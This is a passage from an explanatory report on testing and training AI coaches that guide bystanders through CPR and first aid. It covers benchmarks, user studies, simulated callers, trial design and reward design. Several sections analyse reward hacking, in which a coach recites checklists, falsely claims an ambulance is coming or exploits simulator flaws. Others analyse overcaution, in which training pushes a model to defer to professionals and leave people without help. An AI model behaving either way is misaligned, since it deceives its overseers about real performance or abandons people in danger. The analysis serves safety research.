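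For the conditional cases, HealthBench accepts either a question about the missing fact or an answer that covers what to do in each case. Accepting either is reasonable for someone reading at a desk, but a test of an emergency coach should require it to ask.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the company now also uses HealthBench Professional, a successor built around clinicians' work. Doctors wrote roughly a third of its cases to expose weaknesses in the models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for answers that doctors wrote with unlimited time and web access. Outside that workspace, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8.

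By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 60.5 on HealthBench Professional, according to the tracking site LLM Reference, which warns that Anthropic's scores for its own models are not comparable. The same model scored 33.1 on HealthBench Hard after adjusting for answer length. Those answers averaged 1,751 characters, or roughly 300 words, which would take about two minutes to read aloud. These benchmarks test written medical advice well, but a model could do very well on them and still be unable to coach someone through an emergency.

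### The Oxford study of people using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when lay people have to use the advice. Their randomised study, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed around the brain. Participants had to say what might be wrong and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

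The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then to simulated users (language models playing the patient).

| Who decided | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
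|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47.0% | About 43% |
| Simulated users with the same models | 60.7% | – |

*ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* (heise online) gives the figure of about 43% for the control group, and *Just add humans* (VentureBeat) gives the simulated users' result. People using a model were worse than the controls at naming the condition and no better at choosing what to do. Choosing what to do matters more in an emergency, and the models got that right only a little over half the time even on their own.

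VentureBeat also reports that GPT-4o suggested a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Much of the loss therefore occurred when people described the problem to the model, and much of it when they decided what to believe afterwards. *Bot-ched advice* (Blackburn, 2025) likewise notes that models often raised the right diagnosis during the conversation, but that people no longer considered it by the end.

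How people describe a symptom can change the advice they get. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. One told GPT-4o about suddenly developing "the worst headache ever", and it advised getting immediate medical help. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room. A clinician would have asked how quickly the pain came on.

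The models tested date from 2024, which is the main objection to applying these results today. Newer models know more medicine, but the older ones could already name a relevant condition in 95% of cases, so lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Newer models may also be better at getting people to mention details they would otherwise leave out, which could make a real difference. The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* adds that the participants were acting out an illness, and that the researchers used the models without the background instructions a company would normally add to a health product.

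Emergency coaching avoids some of these difficulties. Because the coach asks the two opening questions and then gives one instruction at a time, the caller doesn't have to guess which facts matter or sort good advice from bad. But she can still say that a gasping man is breathing, or hear "middle of the chest" and press on his stomach. These mistakes would show up in a test with people but not in a test of the AI's text.

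### Simulated callers

A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight by having another language model play the caller. The simulated users in the Oxford study were told to use plain language, keep their messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. They still named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than people did. A developer who relied on them would have greatly overestimated how well the public could use these models.

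Simulated callers are too cooperative partly because language models write clearly and pick up the important details in a reply. They also have no bodies. If a coach tells a simulated caller to put her hands on the middle of the chest, she will probably type "OK, done" and the test will record a success, but a real helper may say the same with her hands in the wrong place.

Developers can make the test harder by keeping the physical facts in a separate program. The program might record that the patient is gasping, the helper's hands are too low and nobody has called an ambulance. The language model playing the helper would receive only the facts she could plausibly notice. If the coach asked whether the patient was breathing, she would say "yes, sort of", and her hands would stay too low until the coach found out and corrected them.

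Simulated callers are useful for finding faults. If an AI withdraws sound advice when a simulated husband insists that he is fine, the developer should fix that, however often real husbands say it. Simulated callers are much less useful for estimating how often an AI will succeed. To estimate that, researchers should run the same cases with untrained people and measure how much the results differ, then repeat the comparison after any large change to the coach or the simulated caller.

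Human actors are better at crying, interrupting and talking over the coach, and a microphone picks up all of it. But they cost more and they know the scenario, so an actor who has played it twenty times may start to answer questions before the coach has finished asking them.

### Manikin trials

There seems to be no published trial in which an AI coached lay people through CPR on a manikin. *Artificial Intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, a scoping review, found 15 relevant studies from 2019 to 2025. Fourteen were proofs of concept in an artificial setting and did not use AI to train anybody.

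Trials of simpler feedback devices show how researchers could test AI coaching. In *Comparison of the effects of using feedback devices*, researchers randomly assigned 160 students with no CPR training to learn CPR with or without a device that gave audio and visual feedback, and then to perform it with or without the device in a simulated arrest. Having the device during the simulated arrest improved their compressions. The same design could separate the effect of training with an AI beforehand from the effect of having its help during an emergency.

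The choice of device matters too. *Do laypersons need App-linked real-time feedback devices for effective resuscitation?* compared four devices in 40 lay people, and the average compression depth fell within the recommended 5 to 6 centimetres with only one of them. The trial has two common weaknesses. The participants' median age was 22.5 and 85% had taken a first-aid course, so they were a poor match for the untrained relatives who make many of these calls. The researchers also lost the data of seven further participants to technical problems. A trial of a coach should count such problems as results, because a coach that fails to connect gives the rescuer no help.

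A good manikin trial of an AI coach would compare it with a trained dispatcher and with no coaching. It would recruit older people and people who speak the language poorly, and let them believe they were testing something else until the manikin "collapsed". In some cases, the patient should be unconscious but breathing normally, to test whether the AI tells people to start CPR unnecessarily.

### From transcripts to a live trial

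Only a live trial lets the AI's advice reach real patients, so a coach should pass the three safer stages in the table first.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts: researchers put recorded and invented calls to the AI | Missing, outdated or dangerous instructions | Whether anyone can follow them |
| Actors and manikins: untrained people follow the AI | Time to first compression, depth, hand position, whether someone calls an ambulance | What people do when the patient is real |
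| Silent running: the AI listens to live calls, but nobody hears it | Mishearing, delays, missed arrests, rare bad advice | How callers would respond to it |
| Randomised trial: some callers get the AI | Whether more patients receive CPR and survive | How it would do in a different service |

The Copenhagen trial ran its system silently when it suppressed alerts. A coaching AI is harder to test this way, because its instructions can be compared fairly with the dispatcher's only up to the first one that differs. After that, the caller is responding to the dispatcher, not the AI, as in the ChatCPR recordings.

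Silent running is still the safest way to look for rare mistakes on calls with real noise and distress. If an AI gives no dangerous advice in 3,000 calls, researchers can be 95% confident that it gives dangerous advice in fewer than about one call in 1,000. This holds only if they check every call and the calls resemble those the AI will later handle. They also have to start counting again after any update that could change the AI's behaviour.

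A dispatcher should listen to the first live calls and be able to take over with one button. This protects the caller, but it means researchers can't learn from those calls how the AI performs alone. They should report each takeover as a failure of the AI unless a review finds that the dispatcher didn't need to step in.

Callers can't give informed consent while someone is dying in front of them. US rules allow some emergency research without it, but require researchers to consult the community and inform the public beforehand, among other safeguards. An independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if patients in the AI group do worse.

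Randomisation is worth this effort because sensible programmes sometimes fail. An app that alerts nearby volunteers did not significantly increase bystander CPR or AED use, according to ICT&health's *CPR alert app fails to improve emergency response in trial* (2026). A North Carolina programme that taught communities and ambulance services to recognise cardiac arrest and act quickly did not increase survival, according to Pkhakadze's *Community CPR and EMS intervention program did not increase survival* (2026). In Arizona, survival rose after dispatchers received training. That was a different kind of programme, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with before-and-after results.

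### How many patients a trial needs

Survival is the outcome that matters most, and it takes a very large trial to measure a change in it. Let p₁ be the share of patients who survive with the usual service and p₂ the share who survive with the AI. The number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning that it would detect a true difference of this size four times in five. To detect a rise in survival from 9% to 11%,

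n = 7.84 × (0.0819 + 0.0979) / 0.02² ≈ 3,500

or about 7,000 patients in all. The Copenhagen service took 1,110 calls about cardiac arrests in 16 months. At that rate, it would need about eight and a half years.

Even this is optimistic. If coached CPR saves one in twenty of the additional patients who receive it, 40 more patients in every 100 would have to receive CPR to raise survival by 2 percentage points. An increase that large might be possible where no dispatcher gives instructions. Where most callers already get them, the extra CPR alone from an improvement the size of Arizona's (9.3 more patients in every 100) would raise survival by about half a percentage point.

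The sample sizes in the next table use the same power and false-positive rate. For outcomes reported as averages, such as time or depth, the formula is n = 2 × 7.84 × (SD / d)², where SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, and d is the difference to detect.

| Outcome | Difference to detect | Per group |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 9% to 11% | 3,500 |
| Survival | 9% to 9.5% | 53,000 |
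| Patients who receive telephone CPR | 43.5% to 52.8%, as in Arizona | 450 |
| Time to recognise the arrest | 15 seconds (SD 1.6 minutes, similar to Copenhagen) | 640 |
| Share of compressions at the right depth, on a manikin | 15 percentage points (SD 35) | 85 |

A study needs fewer patients to detect a larger effect. *Implementation of a dispatch-instruction protocol for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* aimed to raise the share of arrests in which dispatchers gave instructions from 55% to 80%, for which the calculated sample size was 62 patients per group.

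If an AI is to replace dispatchers, researchers have to show that it is not meaningfully worse. If the true survival rate is 9% in both groups, a trial would need about 12,800 patients per group to rule out a drop in survival of 1 percentage point or more. A smaller trial might find "no significant difference" without ruling out one additional death in every 50 patients, so that result would not prove that the AI is safe.

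The numbers rise again if researchers assign whole call centres to the AI rather than single calls. They may have to, because dispatchers who work with the AI on some calls could change how they handle the rest. Patients in the same centre tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The sample size has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients per centre and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. With 100 patients per centre and a ρ of only 0.01, the factor is about 2, which turns 3,500 per group into 7,000.

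### Measures worth using before survival

Most trials of AI coaching will be too small to measure survival, so they will have to measure an outcome between the instruction and survival. That outcome should be hard to improve without helping patients. Sanko and colleagues used the share of patients who received telephone CPR, the time to recognition and the time to the first compression. These are good choices, and dispatch centres can already track similar ones using, for example, the performance indicators in Laerdal's *T-CPR Quality Improvement Toolkit*.

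Average time to the first compression can be misleading because it leaves out callers who never start. Suppose that 50 of 100 callers begin compressions, all after 150 seconds. A better coach gets the same 50 started just as quickly and persuades 30 more to start after 240 seconds. More patients receive CPR and nobody waits longer, but the average rises from 150 to 184 seconds.

The best single measure is probably the share of all patients in cardiac arrest who receive compressions within three minutes of first contact with the coach. It counts missed arrests, refusals and dropped connections as failures, so a coach can't improve its score by leaving out difficult calls. For an AI on the helper's phone, timing should start when the helper opens the AI. Researchers should also record when somebody calls an ambulance, since an AI that speeds up compressions but delays the call could do harm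 overall.

Compression depth, pace and hand position are the next most useful things to measure. Researchers can measure them well on manikins but seldom in a live call. Some defibrillators record compressions, but the helper may have been pushing for several minutes before someone attaches one.

An AI could raise the share of patients who receive CPR by telling almost everyone to start. Unneeded compressions do very little harm, which makes this less of a concern, but a trial should still count how many people received them and record how long they lasted and whether anyone was injured. It should separately count every patient in arrest whose helper was told that CPR was unnecessary.

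Checklist scores and HealthBench results are useful for rejecting weak systems before anyone has to rely on them. Helpers' ratings are less useful, because the callers in Copenhagen and the patients in the Oxford scenarios could not tell good advice from bad as they heard it. A helper may also be grateful for calm guidance even if it had her pressing in the wrong place.

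## Training an AI to coach

A developer who finds a fault in testing can rewrite the AI's instructions or retrain the model. A general-purpose model can already give most of the information in a first-aid manual. It is less reliable at giving one instruction at a time, waiting and checking, and at following the current rules for the patient's location.

### Five routes from a general model to a coach

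The easiest approach is to write the protocol into the prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation starts. Developers can draw on dispatchers' training materials, as the ChatCPR team did, and can update the text the day a guideline changes. But a prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the protocol. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models a short safety instruction, and the worst-performing model still missed more than half of the urgent messages.

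A protocol for all of first aid may be too long for a prompt. Retrieval software instead searches a library of guidelines for each question and adds only the closest passage to the prompt. *Pocket RAG* (2026) does this offline on a phone, because small models are not reliable enough for first aid without it. Retrieval fails when the search finds the wrong passage. For example, a caller who says her husband is "snoring" on the kitchen floor needs the instructions for cardiac arrest, but a search for her words could return advice about sleep.

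Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples, such as first-aid questions paired with good answers. It changes the model's default answers, including their length. But the model also learns any gaps or outdated advice in the examples, and examples with only one answer each don't show it how to react when a helper gets something wrong.

Recorded emergency calls would show a model how dispatchers coach callers through real interruptions and confusion. No published coach seems to have been trained this way. A model that imitated dispatchers perfectly would also imitate their mistakes, and in the median study dispatchers missed about one cardiac arrest in five. Training only on calls where compressions started early would remove some of those mistakes, but it would also favour calls with calm helpers and patients who were already on the floor. The recordings may be more useful for making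 simulated callers talk like real ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. The grader is usually another language model with a rubric (a list of criteria). *RubricsTree* (2026) describes training on HealthBench Consensus questions from the public, where the criteria include emergency referral. Writing a rubric for every case is expensive. According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), reusable criteria worked about as well as rubrics people wrote for each case, and developers can also put the reusable criteria in the prompt.

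The grader can be wrong too. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025), the model being trained grades its own answers. This saves computing power, but a model that misinterprets a criterion when writing an answer may misinterpret it the same way when grading. Adding a little grading by GPT-4.1 helped an 8-billion-parameter model but not a 32-billion-parameter one.

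A simulated caller could replace the rubric, so that the reward depends on what happens in the conversation. The reward would then reflect all the simulator's faults, and training would teach the AI to exploit them.

### HandsOnAid, a coach for places without a signal

Salvi, Muna and Mushfique (2026), in *HandsOnAid*, tested fine-tuning and retrieval on the same small model. They started with Gemma 2B, an open model from 2024, and stored its weights at 4-bit precision so that it would run quickly on a phone. They then fine-tuned it on 4,441 of 5,550 synthetic first-aid questions and answers, keeping the rest for validation and testing. Training took 75 minutes on one graphics card.

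Claude Fable 5 helped the researchers write a separate exam of 41 questions, with reference answers based on Australian and New Zealand guidelines. A medical professional checked the questions and reference answers in two rounds. Four frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3) then marked each response from 0 to 5, with the version that produced it hidden. A response containing any of twelve dangerous errors could score at most 1, and one with no advice beyond calling emergency services could score at most 2.

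| Version | Mean score | Mean on 11 life-threatening cases | Answers flagged as dangerous by any judge / by all four | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.26 | 1.11 | 16 / 6 | 134 |
| Fine-tuned | 2.34 | 1.98 | 9 / 4 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, 8-bit | 2.32 | 1.93 | 11 / 4 | 43 |
| Fine-tuned, second try if too short | 2.36 | 2.11 | 8 / 5 | 45 |
| Fine-tuned with safety gate | 2.32 | 2.11 | 9 / 2 | 42 |
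| Fine-tuned with retrieval | 2.51 | 2.16 | 8 / 4 | 43 |
| Original model with retrieval | 1.39 | 1.14 | 19 / 6 | 162 |

Fine-tuning improved the answers to 34 of the 41 questions, and all four judges agreed on the gain. None of the additions to the fine-tuned model made a clear difference. Even with retrieval, no judge gave any answer full marks, and 13.4% of the marks were 0 or 1.

The marking seems sound. The researchers hid 45 control answers among the real ones, including six with a dangerous instruction added on purpose, and every judge scored all 45 in the expected range. The medical professional also marked 40 real answers and ranked the four versions tested in the same order as the judges. But the study used frontier models only to help write and mark the exam and didn't test them on it, so it doesn't show how much worse a phone model is than a large model with a connection.

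Retrieval had little chance to help because it searched the same 4,441 pairs that the model had trained on. It raised the scores on four questions by more than a point and lowered them on four others by nearly as much, depending on whether the pair it found followed the guidelines. The researchers also switched it off for seven topics on which the collection was weak, including infant choking, opioid overdose and when to move on to a tourniquet. The result is therefore little evidence of how well retrieval from an actual guideline would work.

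For the safety gate, the fine-tuned model checked its own answer against a list of dangers. If it judged the answer unsafe, the user instead received a fixed message saying not to move the person or give them anything by mouth, and to keep checking that they were awake and breathing. The gate reduced the number of answers that all four judges flagged from four to two. But the fixed message can be dangerous too, because someone in cardiac arrest or bleeding heavily could die if the helper only watches them.

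Two of the remaining errors show the limits of such a gate. When asked what to do if ten minutes of firm pressure had not slowed the bleeding from a forearm, the fine-tuned model advised more pressure and never mentioned a tourniquet. It also advised "begin CPR immediately" for a conscious adult who was choking. Neither mistake was on the gate's list, which mostly covered harmful instructions rather than the omission of necessary ones.

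Salvi and colleagues traced some of the errors to the training data. Only five of the 4,441 training answers mentioned a tourniquet, two mentioned naloxone for an opioid overdose, and none mentioned giving five rescue breaths before compressions after a drowning. Abdominal thrusts appeared in 41 answers and chest thrusts in one. Abdominal thrusts counted as a dangerous error in the exam, but the American Heart Association recommends them after back blows, so some answers that failed might pass in the United States.

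The model ran offline on a Pixel 7 Pro. Its answers took an average of 6.9 seconds to start and 14.9 seconds to finish. If every reply took 6.9 seconds to start, six replies before the first compression would add about 41 seconds. At the rate in the Singapore study, that delay would lower the odds of survival by about 28%.

The researchers rightly say HandsOnAid is not ready for emergency use, but it is still useful evidence that a developer should check that the examples contain the current local protocol before training on them. Neither a second pass nor a search of the same examples can supply a step missing from all of them.

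### Who leads the conversation, the protocol or the model

In a protocol-led design, ordinary software follows a doctor-approved flowchart and plays prepared sentences. A language model only sorts answers such as "he's sort of snoring" into the flowchart's categories, translates, and picks an approved reply when the helper refuses. In a model-led design, the language model processes all the input and chooses what to say next.

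*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, sets out the general trade-off between rules and judgement. Clear rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot and don't depend on anyone's good sense, but they cannot anticipate every situation. Anthropic usually prefers to cultivate judgement, but it makes exceptions, including for cases where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical, and a cardiac arrest fits that description.

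CPR suits a scripted protocol because it has few steps and their order hardly varies. In the Russian manikin trial, a recording coached about as well as a live dispatcher. Prepared sentences start instantly and cannot contain an invented fact, and doctors can read them all in advance. When a review finds a bad sentence, developers can replace it without changing the others, whereas retraining a model can alter its behaviour anywhere.

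The best argument for letting the model lead is that real emergencies don't always fit the flowchart. In the Finnish dispatchers' hardest case, for example, there was one helper for a mother and a baby who were both in danger. In the Norwegian trauma calls, reading out every suggested measure would have meant recommending far too much, so somebody had to choose. Sorting answers into categories also loses information. "Breathing now and then, with pauses" might be recorded as "breathing", and the software would then follow the wrong branch.

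The choice depends on how often the flowchart fits. Let f be the share of calls it fits, L the success that a model-led coach loses on those calls compared with the protocol, and G the success it gains on the rest. Letting the model lead is better when

(1 − f)G > fL

If the flowchart fits 90% of cardiac arrest calls and the model does 2 percentage points worse than the flowchart on those, the model has to do more than 18 points better on the other 10% to come out ahead overall. If the flowchart fits only half of trauma calls and the model again does 2 points worse on those, it needs a gain of just over 2 points on the other half.

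Nobody seems to have compared the two designs in a trial. For cardiac arrest, the protocol should probably lead, with the model able to depart from it for a stated reason that reviewers can check later. For injuries and births, the case for letting the model lead is stronger, but ordinary software should still enforce a few rules, such as never ending the conversation before somebody has called for help.

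### Writing a reward that does not pay for speeches

The obvious way to train a coach by reinforcement learning is to reuse the checklist. Let mᵢ be 1 if the coach mentions guideline item i and 0 if it does not, and let wᵢ be the item's weight. The reward is

R₁ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Since every weight is positive, mentioning another item can never lower the reward. If there are 20 items worth a point each, a coach that recites all of them before the helper has moved earns 20 points, while one that mentions eight and gets her pushing earns 8. Training therefore makes recitation more likely.

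This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the job better. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in training with rubrics and proposes protocol-level rubrics as a remedy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) regraded answers from successive stages of training by the unanimous verdict of three judges. Developers could copy this check, which can expose gains that appear only under the original grader. But three judges with the same checklist would all give the recitation full marks.

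Penalising length would help only a little. The model would drop whichever items took the most words for each point, and getting a heavy man onto the floor takes many words. A better reward pays for what the helper does:

R₂ = Σ wᵢaᵢ(0.9)^tᵢ − Me − Fu

Here aᵢ is 1 if the helper correctly performs an action this patient needs, and tᵢ is the number of minutes from the start until she does. The 0.9 makes each action worth a tenth less for every minute of delay, as in the earlier illustration. The penalty M applies if the patient needed an ambulance and nobody called one within a minute (e = 1). The smaller penalty F applies if somebody called one unnecessarily (u = 1).

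The table scores two invented calls, with the time of each action in brackets. In both, somebody called an ambulance at once.

| | Most it can earn | Reciting coach | Step-by-step coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| R₁: items mentioned | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| R₂: compressions start | 10 | 7.3 (3 min) | 8.5 (1.5 min) |
| R₂: hands in the right place | 4 | 2.9 (3 min) | 3.4 (1.5 min) |
| R₂: right depth and pace | 6 | 0 (never) | 4.9 (2 min) |
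| R₂: total | 20 | 10.2 | 16.8 |

If M is 20 and nobody calls an ambulance, the step-by-step coach falls to −3.2, so good compressions cannot make up for the missing call. The penalty for unnecessary calls is needed because a coach trained with M alone would send an ambulance to everyone. If p is the probability that the patient needs one, calling is better when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

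With M at 20 and F at 1, the coach learns to have someone call whenever p is above about 5%. The two penalties therefore determine the threshold for calling, so whoever sets them should choose them deliberately and with the ambulance service's agreement.

R₂ can be hacked too. "The ambulance is on its way" gets people to start, so a coach rewarded for action may learn to say it when no ambulance is coming. The grader should cancel the whole reward for a false statement like that. Some training calls should also involve a patient who has refused CPR in advance. Those calls should reward the coach for confirming the refusal and accepting it. Otherwise, the coach will learn to pressure every relative until they give in.

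### What a text simulator cannot supply

The second reward needs aᵢ and tᵢ, which depend on what the helper physically does. Even if a separate program tracks the simulated helper's hands, someone has to supply it with data on how often people misplace their hands after each wording of an instruction, how long it takes to drag a husband off a sofa, and how fast a 70-year-old tires.

If those numbers are wrong, the coach will learn to exploit the errors. For example, if the words "middle of his chest" always put the hands in the right place in the simulator, the coach will learn to say the phrase and never check where the hands are. It would score perfectly in simulation but fail to notice when a real helper presses on the stomach.

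The simulator's rates of error and delay have to come from untrained people following instructions on manikins with sensors, with each delay timed from the end of the instruction to the movement. A few hundred people could provide realistic rates. People cannot replace the simulator altogether, because a training run of 100,000 five-minute calls would take more than 8,300 hours of their time. A second group could then show whether the trained coach does as well with people as it did in simulation.

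Training environments for emergency medicine are starting to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites one called Healthcraft. There seems to be no environment yet for coaching an untrained helper through physical tasks.

### When caution leaves someone without help

Penalties for harmful advice can also teach a model to say nothing useful. Suppose that a correct instruction earns 1 point, a harmful one loses 5, and "please consult a medical professional" scores 0. If q is the chance that the model's instruction is correct, giving it has a higher expected score than deferring only when q − 5(1 − q) > 0, which means q must be above about 83%. That threshold may be reasonable while a dispatcher is on the line.

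When a hiker with no signal asks how to help a bleeding friend, deflecting should lose points because the friend goes on bleeding. If it loses 3 points, instructing has the higher expected score whenever q is above 33%. The same reply deserves a different score depending on whether anyone else can help, so the training cases need to include people who have nobody else to ask.

Small choices in scoring can hide the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compared HealthBench's usual scoring with a version that gives credit for each harmful thing an answer avoids. Scores were always higher under the second version because the model already avoided most of the harms. If a rubric has 10 points for useful advice and a 10-point penalty for one dangerous instruction, a blank answer scores 0 out of 10 under the usual scoring and 10 out of 20 under the second.

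Developers also have commercial reasons to prefer caution. The October Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside preventing serious harm to people. A chatbot that sends everyone to a doctor is easier to defend in court than one that told someone to tighten a belt around a leg.

Askell and Carlsmith argue against this kind of caution. They count refusing over unlikely harms, adding too many disclaimers and giving poor medical answers out of excessive caution as failures, and write that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They also warn that the effects of narrow training can spread. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that does not serve the person, might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs. This is their working theory of how models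 generalise, and they do not test it on emergencies. If it is right, a model trained to add disclaimers to ordinary health answers could also add them while coaching a bystander during a cardiac arrest.

Training should penalise a referral that replaces an urgent action, but not one that accompanies it. In most emergencies, the AI can have someone call an ambulance and also coach urgent action such as chest compressions. Confident amateurs can kill people, and an AI that is willing to instruct will sometimes be wrong where a referral would have been right, but the call limits the harm if the AI's advice is poor.

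### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish about risk to life

Under Claude's constitution, the model should by default "refer users to relevant emergency services or provide basic safety information" when a life is at risk, whatever instructions a company gives when it builds a product on Claude. If a customer tells a bank's Claude-based assistant that his wife has collapsed, the assistant should do this even if the bank has told it to discuss only accounts. Companies also may not use Claude to stop people from getting help they urgently need.

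This rule is a minimum. Telling the hiker to call an ambulance would satisfy it because of the "or", but Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to be really helpful more broadly, which points to coaching him as well. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised emergency coach might have different rules. Anthropic also concedes that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

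Anthropic's support page, *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, tells people in a medical emergency to contact emergency services or go to the nearest emergency room. For suicide risk, Anthropic uses a small classifier that scans conversations and displays a banner with local helplines. A banner suits someone who is typing, but a helper giving chest compressions may never see it.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists the five values that structure the new version: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people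 affected. These principles are general, so a developer would have to work out what they require when somebody stops breathing.

An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more direct. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a section headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm" and a rule about providing information without giving regulated advice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the October revision similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the same red lines, so what OpenAI expects of its models in emergencies has probably not changed much.

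OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training a model to handle crises, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The updated model gave 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of standards OpenAI had set itself. Those standards concern emotional distress, not first aid, but the result suggests that targeted training can change how a model handles a crisis.

Both companies' rules give great weight to what the user wants, but in a bystander emergency the user is not the patient. On Mowshowitz's reading of the new Spec, the model should warn people about a bad choice and then let them make it. That makes sense for an angry email, but it doesn't settle what to do when a bystander refuses to call an ambulance for an unconscious stranger. Askell and Carlsmith limit the user's authority to the user's own life and ask Claude to consider the wellbeing of others, which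 points towards calling the ambulance. Anyone building an emergency coach should write that rule down instead of leaving the model to infer it.

A coach trained on thousands of simulated collapses might mistake a real one for another exercise. A new rule in the Spec tells OpenAI's models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, not just side effects, and it certainly should for a coach that can dial the emergency number.
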